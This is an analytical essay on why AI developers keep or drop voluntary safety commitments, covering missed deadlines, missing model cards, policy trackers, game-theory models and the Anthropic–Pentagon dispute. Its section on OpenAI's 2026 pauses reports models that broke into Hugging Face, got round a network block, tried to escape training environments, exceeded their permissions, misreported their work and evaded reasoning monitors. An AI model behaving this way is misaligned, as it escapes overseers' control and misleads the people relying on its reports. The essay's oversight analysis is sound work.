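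Drew reported the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* about a month after the release. xAI had published the score itself, so anyone could find the breach by comparing the score with the limit in the policy. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%.

Some companies that signed at Seoul never published a framework. The deadline was the AI summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and on 19 February The Midas Project (2025) announced in a press release that signatories had fallen short. Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six of the twenty signatories as having published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had published only a summary of its existing practices, and Samsung only a framework for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

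The six did not all have the same amount of time. The change log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that officials added more organisations on 7 February 2025, days before the deadline. 01.AI and Minimax were not among the original sixteen signatories. A reader can check this against an older copy, such as the September 2024 version that AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* is based on.

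Ten months without a framework or a new date looks more like withdrawal than delay, especially when twelve other companies have published frameworks.

### Models released without a safety report

Developers usually publish a "model card" or "system card" with a major model, describing what it can do and how they tested it. The companies that signed the 2023 White House commitments promised reports on all significant new public releases. The table lists four releases that came without a new report.

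| Model | Release | Who noticed | Company's explanation | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Reporters, within about ten days | The release was "experimental", and the card would come when the model was generally available | Google published a card in mid-April |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | Reporters, the next day | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model | OpenAI published no system card |
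| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | Researchers at rival companies, within about a week | A safety adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results | xAI published a card on 20 August |
| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think | 12 February 2026 | The Midas Project, which questioned Google | Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had already tested | Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a week later |

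Google and OpenAI defended themselves by narrowing which releases need a report. Some of their distinctions are sensible, since a company should not have to write a long report on every minor update, and GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model. Google's "experimental" label for Gemini 2.5 Pro is a weaker excuse, because people outside the company were already using the model and could have misused it as easily as a finished product.

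In the Deep Think case, whether Google kept its commitment may depend on facts that only Google has. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". The updated Deep Think, a mode for difficult problems, scored 84.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the unreleased Gemini 3.1 Pro, which would mean that the public used a new model for seven days while Google cited tests of the old one.

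The timing fits but is not proof. The gap between the two scores is also partly misleading, since Deep Think uses more computing power on each question than the ordinary model. When The Midas Project asked again, Google said it had done additional safety evaluations. If so, it may have kept its promise to test, but outsiders could not check the results.

Reading a safety report in full can also reveal problems that checking whether it was published on time would miss. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with "High" cyber capability. According to Gallagher, OpenAI says in the introduction to the model's safety report that it is activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the standard in its framework. OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require safeguards against misaligned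 behaviour only for models that could also work by themselves for long periods. Critics, including Adler, thought the wording was clear.

### False alarms

Many edits don't change what a company has committed to do. The tracker ConductAtlas recorded a redesign of OpenAI's safety page that cut it from 14 sentences to 11 and changed three others, but described OpenAI's stated commitments as materially the same. That assessment also needs checking, because ConductAtlas labels some of its descriptions as written by a model and "not read by a person".

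A missing page may have moved. Anthropic's hub page on voluntary commitments has had two addresses, so a dead link to one would not prove that the company had deleted the text. Documents can also be renamed. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* records that xAI rebranded its terms of service as "SpaceXSI", so a search for the old name could miss the new document. Searching for a distinctive phrase from the old text usually works better than searching for its title.

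Companies also split and merge documents. For example, Anthropic dropped radiological, nuclear and cyber risks from version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, but says that all of them are covered by its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it had already published in December 2025. A reader who compared only the two versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy would wrongly conclude that the company had stopped promising to assess those risks.

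A promise can still become weaker when it moves to another document. Gallagher calls the Frontier Compliance Framework significantly thinner than the older, voluntary policy because it sorts risks into tiers but attaches no binding safeguards. The framework does have legal force in California, which the older policy lacks. A reader who finds a deleted duty in another document still has to compare the verb, threshold and scope of the two versions before calling the deletion harmless.

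### What outsiders cannot see

Even a careful comparison covers only what a company publishes. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about this, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework. The framework sets out what OpenAI requires, but it could not show how many days the testers had. OpenAI has denied compromising on safety.

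Companies can also reassign staff without telling anyone. The newsletter Obsolete learned from the spokesperson that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had been working under a new leader for two months. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so "siloed" that they could never really tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. Archived web pages will not reveal changes that even employees cannot follow.

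Outside reviewers see more, but they may not be free to report it. METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI was about to publish. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it, so it was still testing at least one fine-tuned model a few months after Adler noticed that the general requirement was gone. METR kept the scope of its review deliberately narrow and made 17 recommendations. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for its public account. METR disclosed this at the top of the account. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contains a promise to let outside evaluators publish without interference.

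A reader can find some changes in practice by comparing a company's successive safety reports. These may show that the testing period became shorter, that fewer outsiders took part, or that the company tested an earlier version of the model than the one it released. If a report stops giving these details, that is worth recording too.

Researchers can also test the models themselves. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system that tracks which topics models refuse to write about. The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5, OpenAI's moderation tool and DeepSeek (in English and Chinese) on more than 400 social issues. They found evidence that the system could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. The same approach could show whether a model still refuses requests for help with weapons.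 It cannot reveal weaker security for model weights or a smaller safety team, because users don't encounter either.

### Which trackers are still running

Several organisations already do part of this work. Some use software to capture pages and mark what has changed, as Open Terms Archive has done twice a day since November 2025 for major generative AI providers. Others have people read and judge the policies. The Future of Life Institute, for example, uses outside reviewers for its AI Safety Index.

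| Tracker | What it covers | Method | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConductAtlas | Terms, data policies and safety frameworks on 59 AI platforms | Software, with descriptions written by a model | Autumn 2026 |
| AI Safety Index | Nine companies, on 37 indicators | Seven reviewers give grades | July 2026 |
| Watchtower, from The Midas Project | Changes to major developers' safety policies, and breaches of them | People investigate and write up each case | Spring 2026 |
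| SaferAI's study | Twelve safety frameworks | Researchers score 65 criteria | Early 2026 |
| METR's index | Frameworks of the companies that signed at Seoul | People collect links and list who has published nothing | December 2025 |
| Open Terms Archive | 56 documents from 12 services | Software captures them twice a day | Running since November 2025 |
| AI Lab Watch's commitments page | Promises by AI companies | One author compiles a list | Unclear |

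When AI Lab Watch launched its page, the author intended to keep it up to date, but readers should check the date of each entry before relying on it. Even an abandoned list can be a useful record of what companies were promising at the time.

According to Axios, reviewers for the AI Safety Index concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, and called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, because the grades combine many aspects of safety. A company's rank can therefore stay high, or even rise, after it withdraws a promise.

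Axios also points out that the institute campaigns for strong action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer its survey. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights and let customers add their own safety controls. These are reasons to check the index against a company's own policies before accusing it.

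Software is better than people at catching small edits, since nobody at a watchdog group can reread 56 documents twice a day. But it only compares pages that exist, so it would not have flagged xAI's missed deadline or the missing report on GPT-4.1. Anyone using it also needs a calendar of promised dates and a list of new models.

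## When commitments are dropped and when they are kept

Software can show that a developer has deleted a promise, but not why. The reasons need explaining because the same developer can drop one promise and defend another at great expense in the same week, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Why a good promise can be bad to keep

A promise that was best to make may not be best to keep. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, and Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott analysed it in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never pay for flood defences there. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once houses are standing on the plain, the government does better to protect them, and people who foresee this build there anyway.

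The government's best choice in this example changes only because people have already acted. Its goals stay the same, and it learns nothing new. Changing its mind because of a new survey of the river would be a different problem, and easier to justify.

A pause commitment can fail in the same way. A developer starts to benefit when it announces the promise, because researchers who care about safety may join and legislators may decide that regulation can wait. Most of the burden comes later, when a model nears the threshold for pausing and the developer has already received many of the benefits.

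### A simple model

Suppose that keeping a promise costs a developer C. If it withdraws the promise, outsiders notice with probability p and impose a penalty F, such as lost customers or a fine. The developer also loses T, the value of continued trust among people who would know about the withdrawal anyway, such as its own staff. A developer that cares only about these amounts keeps the promise if

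C < p × F + T

In an example with invented numbers, keeping a promise to delay a model costs a developer $100 million. Breaking it costs $20 million in lost staff trust, plus a $150 million penalty if the withdrawal is discovered. Announcing the withdrawal would cost the full $170 million, so the developer keeps the promise. But if it can withdraw quietly with only a 30% chance of discovery, its expected loss is 0.3 × $150 million + $20 million, or $65 million, which is cheaper than keeping the promise. The chance of discovery would have to exceed 53% to prevent this.

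That version overstates the appeal of secrecy, because people also punish concealment. Suppose the penalty for a quiet reversal that outsiders discover rises to $400 million, while an open withdrawal still costs $170 million in total.

| Chance of discovery | Expected loss from a quiet reversal | Cheapest choice if keeping the promise costs $100 million | Cheapest choice if keeping it costs $200 million |
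|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $60 million | Withdraw quietly | Withdraw quietly |
| 30% | $140 million | Keep | Withdraw quietly |
| 50% | $220 million | Keep | Withdraw openly |

With these numbers, a developer expects to lose less from a quiet reversal than from an open one whenever the chance of discovery is below 37.5%. This could help explain why Anthropic announced the end of its pause commitment, which was in a policy that many people read closely, while OpenAI never published how much computing power its Superalignment team received, which only insiders could measure.

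Nobody knows the values of F and T, and there is little evidence on how large the penalties are. Leaders may also keep a promise because they believe in it. Their conviction could count as part of T, but an analyst who adds motives after seeing the outcome can make the formula fit any result. The formula is safer to use for predicting the direction of a change's effect. Withdrawal becomes more likely when a promise becomes harder to keep or when its withdrawal becomes harder to notice.

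### Two developers waiting for each other

How much a developer loses by pausing also depends on what its rivals do. Suppose developers A and B would each pause only if the other did. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's value first. The numbers are again invented.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A continues | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A does better by pausing too (4 instead of 3). If B continues, A does better by continuing (2 instead of 0). Both developers prefer a joint pause to a race, but they can still race if neither trusts the other to pause.

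If A thinks B will pause with probability q, A's expected payoff is 4q from pausing and 3q + 2(1 − q) from continuing, so pausing is better only if q is greater than two thirds. This threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. If A needs all of them to pause, and each does so independently with a probability of 90%, the chance of a joint pause falls from 73% with three rivals to 66% with four, which is just below the two thirds A needs.

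Reliable information about rivals can solve this problem, but only if the developers prefer a joint pause. Suppose that continuing while the other pauses is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner takes the market. Each developer then continues whatever the other does, and better information doesn't help. A penalty for continuing would be needed. If the penalty is greater than 1, each developer again prefers to pause if the other does. If it is greater than 2, each does best by pausing whatever its rival does.

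In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. It proposes common standards and has published its models' perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) over time to help create a shared measure of progress. But outsiders cannot verify the figures, which come from OpenAI's internal code, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Rivals therefore have little reason to raise their estimate of q. OpenAI also does not say how anyone would enforce the limits it proposes, which matters if the winner would take the market.

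### When the cost arrives

If the model is right, withdrawals should cluster shortly before a promise falls due, when a vague future burden becomes a delay to a particular product. Several cases fit. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. xAI left its capability thresholds out of its framework the month after it released a model that exceeded them. The EU's postponement came into force six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. Timing alone does not prove bad faith, though, because people also find real flaws in a rule when they prepare to follow it.

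OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a commitment being kept. When the model approached the Critical threshold, OpenAI restricted its own work on the model, although it could have reinterpreted or raised the threshold. The restriction had drawbacks, which are discussed below.

### When rivals do not follow

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was an attempt to get many competitors to keep the same promise. A United Nations body launched it in April 2021 with 43 banks, which pledged to align their lending and investment with net-zero emissions by 2050. Membership later passed 140. A bank that refuses to lend to an oil company may lose the business to a rival, so each member had reason to care what the others did.

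Goldman Sachs left the alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election. The other five of the six largest American banks followed within about a month, and big Canadian banks left soon afterwards. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen its requirements. HSBC left in July, Barclays and UBS left in August, and the alliance closed in October.

The American departures are weak evidence of how rivals' exits affect a bank's decision to leave, because Republican officials had been threatening banks over climate alliances and were about to gain power in Washington. The later European departures are better evidence. Barclays said that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's plans. The alliance had already loosened its rules, but that did not keep the remaining large members from leaving.

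Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, so leaving the alliance did not prove that a bank had dropped its promise. It did remove one of the places where others could hold the bank to that promise. Likewise, if an AI developer leaves an industry body, someone would have to look at the developer's own policy to see whether its commitments still stand.

Two AI developers have recently slowed down, each without waiting for the other. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 although it didn't know what its rivals were doing. InfoCom reported that Anthropic announced a six-week delay to pre-training in November and said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident. Neither case contradicts the game, because a pause of a few weeks concedes much less to rivals than one that might last years. Each developer could reasonably have valued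 a short pause at more than the 0 in the table, even if it paused alone.

### When power changes hands

A new government rarely suffers for breaking its predecessor's promise. The public blames the old government for having made a bad promise, or the new one wins credit for ending it. In the model, F and T therefore shrink and can become negative. Trump's repeal of Biden's AI order fits this pattern well, since he had campaigned on repealing it. So does the British government's decision in 2024 to shelve its predecessor's computing projects.

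But the American testing centre survived the same change of president, and Trump's officials later asked Congress to more than double its budget. They had their own uses for the centre, including testing foreign models. A promise can therefore last after the people who made it leave office if their successors want the measure for different reasons, though the successors may then change its purpose.

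The same thing may happen inside a company when the people who backed a promise leave. OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in the same month its two leaders left. But the team had already complained of a shortage of computing power, so such departures may result from a withdrawal as well as cause it.

### When the payers are organised

*The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (R. Kent Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians often try harder to avoid blame than to earn credit, because voters notice losses more than gains of the same size. To avoid blame, politicians keep awkward choices off the agenda, hand them to someone else or find a scapegoat. Sometimes they welcome a rule that takes a choice away from them, since nobody can then blame them for it.

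Paul Pierson used this idea to explain why cutting a programme is so different from creating one. His book *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compared Britain under Margaret Thatcher with the United States under Ronald Reagan. Both leaders wanted large cuts, but most of the welfare state survived. Pensioners know when they are losing money and can organise against it, while each taxpayer gains only a little from a cut. Politicians who wanted cuts therefore tried to hide them, divide the recipients or compensate some of the recipients.

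AI safety measures give almost everyone a little protection, but nobody can tell whether a particular test saved them, so the measures have no group of defenders comparable to pensioners. The cost falls on a few companies that know exactly what they are paying and can hire lobbyists. By Pierson's reasoning, politicians should find AI safety measures easier to cut than pensions and have less need to hide the cuts.

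Colorado's AI Act fits this prediction. Legislators weakened the law openly. The companies that would have had to comply knew it would affect them, but future job applicants did not yet know that an AI system would reject them.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. State attorneys general had opposed the ban, which would have taken away their power to enforce those laws. The public, though scattered, benefited because an organised group happened to want the same thing. Officials might not give the same support to a measure that protects the public without giving them more power.

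Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform's survival depends less on how popular it was when it passed than on whether it changes who has power and what people have invested in. In 1986 Congress removed many special exemptions from the income tax, then added new ones over the following years. Airline deregulation, which Congress passed in 1978, lasted much better. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares, and airlines reorganised their businesses around the open market, so returning to regulation would have been expensive for them.

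Few AI safety measures have been in force long enough to create investments of this kind. Firms that sell tests and audits could come to support mandatory testing, but they might defend useless tests as readily as good ones.

### When a large customer objects: Anthropic and the Pentagon

A customer can also make a promise harder to keep. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose.

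Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, and he issued the formal determination on 3 March. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that the designation let the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defence work. The designation did not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic stood to lose business from defence contractors as well as its own contract.

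The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

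The appeals judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use restrictions built into Claude to block military work the contract allowed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

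Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

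The dispute became public in the same week that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment. Anthropic had defended dropping the commitment by arguing that one developer acting alone achieves little. The same argument applies to the military limits, because the Pentagon can buy another company's model and Anthropic's refusal could not by itself prevent either use. The behaviour of rivals therefore can't fully explain why Anthropic gave up one promise and kept the other.

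The difference in potential damage to the business may be a better explanation. Losing military business is expensive, but the company can carry on developing models for everyone else, whereas Anthropic's leaders feared that a pause could last for years. The Pentagon had also made its demand public, so everybody would have noticed a retreat, and Anthropic could hardly have presented it as a technical update to a policy. Anthropic's leaders may also have cared more about these limits. The public record does not show whether they acted from conviction or calculation, since either would have led them to refuse.

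The case may discourage other developers from keeping their safety commitments. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to such a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The majority's reasoning may also discourage developers from building limits into their models, because the judges accepted built-in limits as grounds for concern. Yet such limits are harder to drop quietly than those that exist only on a web page.

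### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI slowed its own work several times between July and September 2026. It had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). The table compares each decision with three possible explanations.

| Decision | OpenAI's framework | An incident | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
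| July: stops research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | OpenAI had not yet reported that Astra might be Critical | Strong: OpenAI acted immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face | Hard to separate from the incident |
| 7 August: pauses work on Astra that does not meet new security rules | Strong: OpenAI cites it | Astra was not involved in the break-in | Possible |
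| Announced 18 August: pauses some training of its latest models for two weeks and holds back its largest planned run | Partial: the pause went beyond Astra | Partial: OpenAI cites the break-in as well | Possible |
| 20 September: stops training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | Weak: no capability threshold triggered it | Strong: a model had just got round a network block | Probably secondary |
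| Reported 28 September: shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Weak: the failed tests measured behaviour, not dangerous capability | No single incident | Possible |

The framework best explains the decision of 7 August. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company acted when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) likewise describes the slowdown as a requirement of the framework.

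But OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that fell short of its new security rules, and some training continued under those rules. This is consistent with the promise only if the new rules count as the safeguards OpenAI had to specify.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week pause. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini, and Fortune (2026) later reported that OpenAI had paused some training in response to the break-in. These statements can all be true, because the safeguards and the pause are different things. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for all the latest models that OpenAI meant to release. A rule about Critical models could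 not by itself have required such a broad pause.

The September pause is easier to explain. OpenAI stopped training and evaluation for 11 days after a research model exploited a faulty network setting and gained limited access to the internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the training environment, OpenAI fixed the flaws they found, and training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI was still writing the relevant rules during the pause. On 28 September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was working on a framework for this.

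OpenAI was under outside pressure all summer. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) reports that members of Congress were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Safety experts had also signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of development, and OpenAI adopted the word "pacing". Because the pressure lasted all summer, it cannot explain why OpenAI stopped on particular days. It probably took effect through the incidents. Weaver's theory suggests that after one public break-in, the blame for a second would have been much greater, so a pause became the safer choice for the company's leaders.

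GPT-6.1 Astra differs because OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety systems work, said the model had not met the company's standard for staying within its permissions. It was also more likely to mislead users about what it had done, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

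OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. Businesses don't want an agent that uses services without permission and then misreports its work. OpenAI could still use the underlying model for further training, so it did not lose its whole investment.

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, points out that it was also better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so GPT-6.2 may still have been a large improvement on the shelved GPT-6.1. But OpenAI's standard evidently allows a new model to be worse than an older one on some measures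 of honesty.

OpenAI has not published the total cost of these decisions. It says that meeting the new security standards took substantial engineering work and delayed its research. It also estimates that its new monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. These are real sacrifices, but pauses of 11 days and two weeks reveal little about what OpenAI would do if its framework required it to stop for a year.

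### What a handful of cases can support

These cases are a poor sample. We know about them because something dramatic happened, such as a lawsuit or a cancelled product. Companies that keep their promises rarely make the news, and the sample can't include reversals that nobody has discovered. The model predicts quiet reversals where outsiders are least likely to see them, so the missing cases may be the most important ones.

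The conditions also tend to occur together. American banks left their alliance while power was changing hands in Washington and their rivals were leaving. In Colorado, the start date was approaching while companies were lobbying and suing. Most of the developer cases come from two companies in a single year, and each company knew what the other was doing. With so few cases, almost any of the conditions could explain a particular outcome.

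Anthropic's refusal shows that developers do not always give way when a promise becomes expensive, and OpenAI's September pause shows that a developer may stop even if its rivals do not. So few cases cannot show how often developers keep expensive promises or stop alone.

A better test would start with a list of promises, such as the White House commitments, fixed before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could record how burdensome each promise would be, how visible a withdrawal would be and what rivals were doing, then recheck every promise each year. The scores from Wang and colleagues could be a starting point.

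## What withdrawal costs those who withdraw

What a government or developer loses by dropping a promise depends on who notices and what they can do about it. Voters can turn against a government, staff can resign, customers can buy elsewhere and courts can award damages. The most careful measurements of this loss come from experiments about threats of war, because researchers could vary the promise while keeping everything else the same.

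### Experiments on broken threats

The political scientist James Fearon developed the theory of audience costs in 1994 to explain why governments believe some threats from other countries. A leader who backs down from a public threat risks punishment at home, perhaps at the next election. Foreign governments know this, so they take public threats more seriously.

Real crises are a poor test of the theory. Levy, McKoy and colleagues point out in *Backing Out or Backing In?* that leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down avoid making the threat, so the largest audience costs rarely appear in the historical record. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, used survey experiments instead. Respondents read that one country had invaded another. In one version the US president stayed out, and in another the president threatened to send troops but did not.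 The empty threat lowered support for the president by 16 percentage points. Levy and colleagues report that 72% of respondents attributed their disapproval to the president's "saying one thing and doing another".

They repeated the experiment in 2014 with 2,226 Americans recruited online and added a scenario in which a president breaks a promise to stay out. Some respondents also read that the president had changed course because of new information.

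| What the president said | What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval when citing new information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | Not tested |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Not tested |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Breaking the threat led to a 22-point loss compared with staying out from the start. Breaking the promise to stay out led to a 12-point loss compared with sending troops as threatened. New information erased the 12-point loss and turned the 22-point loss into a 14-point gain.

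That gain may not be reliable. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz tested the same excuse in 2012. They found that 39% of participants approved of a president who backed down because of new information, compared with 33% for one who had stayed out all along, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results of the two experiments are more consistent in showing that a good reason can remove the penalty.

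A pause commitment resembles the promise to stay out, because both are promises not to do something, so the smaller penalty is the better guide to what a developer might lose by dropping a pause commitment. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents may have understood "stay out" as "stay out for now", which would make the later decision look less like a broken promise. If so, breaking a pause commitment with a precise trigger should bring a larger penalty than breaking a vague one.

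### How far the results carry over

Politicians also lose support when they change position on domestic policy. *The Role of Elite Accounts in Mitigating the Negative Effects of Repositioning* (Robison, 2016) tested this with a candidate who switched sides on an immigration bill and a member of Congress who switched on a patent bill. When neither explained the switch, their ratings fell by 0.30 and 0.40 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely people's ratings vary).

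The size of the loss depended on the explanation. The member of Congress who cited new information lost almost nothing, while one who appealed to personal conscience lost 0.15. The candidate who simply weighed the bill's good and bad effects lost 0.26, nearly as much as the candidate who gave no reason.

The patent experiment is probably a closer comparison for AI safety than an invasion is, since few voters follow patent law. In that experiment, a member of Congress whom fact-checkers had cleared of switching still lost 0.28. So a watchdog that accuses a developer of dropping a promise, when the developer has only moved the text to another page, may do damage that a correction does not repair.

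Real AI companies are likely to face smaller penalties, for at least two reasons. Every respondent who judged a broken promise had just read about it, whereas real audiences have to find out. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press for this reason. The public can't penalize a reversal that no journalist or watchdog notices. Penalizing a company can also take more effort than telling a survey that you disapprove of a president, because a business that stops using Claude has to replace it.

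Robison's respondents, however, heard only the politician's explanation, with no opponent to dispute it. Anthropic's critics publicly disputed its reasons for dropping the pause, which should have made those reasons less effective. The respondents who read about new information also had no reason to doubt that it existed, so the experiments can't show whether people recognize a false excuse.

Researchers disagree about what audiences punish when a leader breaks a promise. Levy and colleagues found that respondents worried mainly about whether other countries would believe future American promises. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) argues that people judge a leader's competence by how the crisis turns out. Audiences also sometimes prefer that the leader break the promise. Clark, in *Trade Rage*, found that Americans disapproved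 of a president who threatened tariffs but generally supported backing down, apparently because they did not want to pay higher prices.

If people judge developers mainly by outcomes, a developer that drops a safety promise will lose little until the kind of accident the promise was supposed to prevent has happened.

Even a large loss of approval may not be enough to make someone keep a promise. Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. A president who would lose 16 points by backing down and 20 by fighting still has a reason to back down. Similarly, a developer may still have a reason to break a commitment if keeping it would mean delaying a model.

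### Staff who resign and legislators who write letters

Employees know more than the public and are expensive to replace. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month, OpenAI formed a new board safety committee that included Altman, but it did not restore the Superalignment team, and Leike joined Anthropic.

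OpenAI lost a leading researcher to a competitor and still withdrew the measure. But the resignation also gave outsiders grounds to question the company. In July 2024 five US senators wrote to OpenAI and asked whether it would honour its promise of 20% of its computing power. Altman answered publicly within two weeks, but he used the looser wording, which let OpenAI count almost any safety work towards the promise.

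Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI a month before Leike, said he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the press reported on these agreements, OpenAI said it would not enforce them. Other former employees then had less to lose by speaking out, but the change did not restore any safety measure.

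When an employee resigns and voices concern, that is not always evidence that the company dropped a promise. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, left two weeks before the company dropped its pause commitment. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not name a commitment that Anthropic had broken.

In August 2025, sixty British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. They asked the company to say clearly when it would publish such reports in future. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

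The letter's signatories had no power to demand documents or impose a fine. Six months later Google released its updated Deep Think without a new report, and again said it had already done the necessary tests. The letter may have made Google more careful about other releases, but it did not settle which releases need a report.

Governments have visibly suffered even less for withdrawing AI promises. A committee of MPs criticised the British government for having no law on frontier AI, but no election result shows that voters cared.

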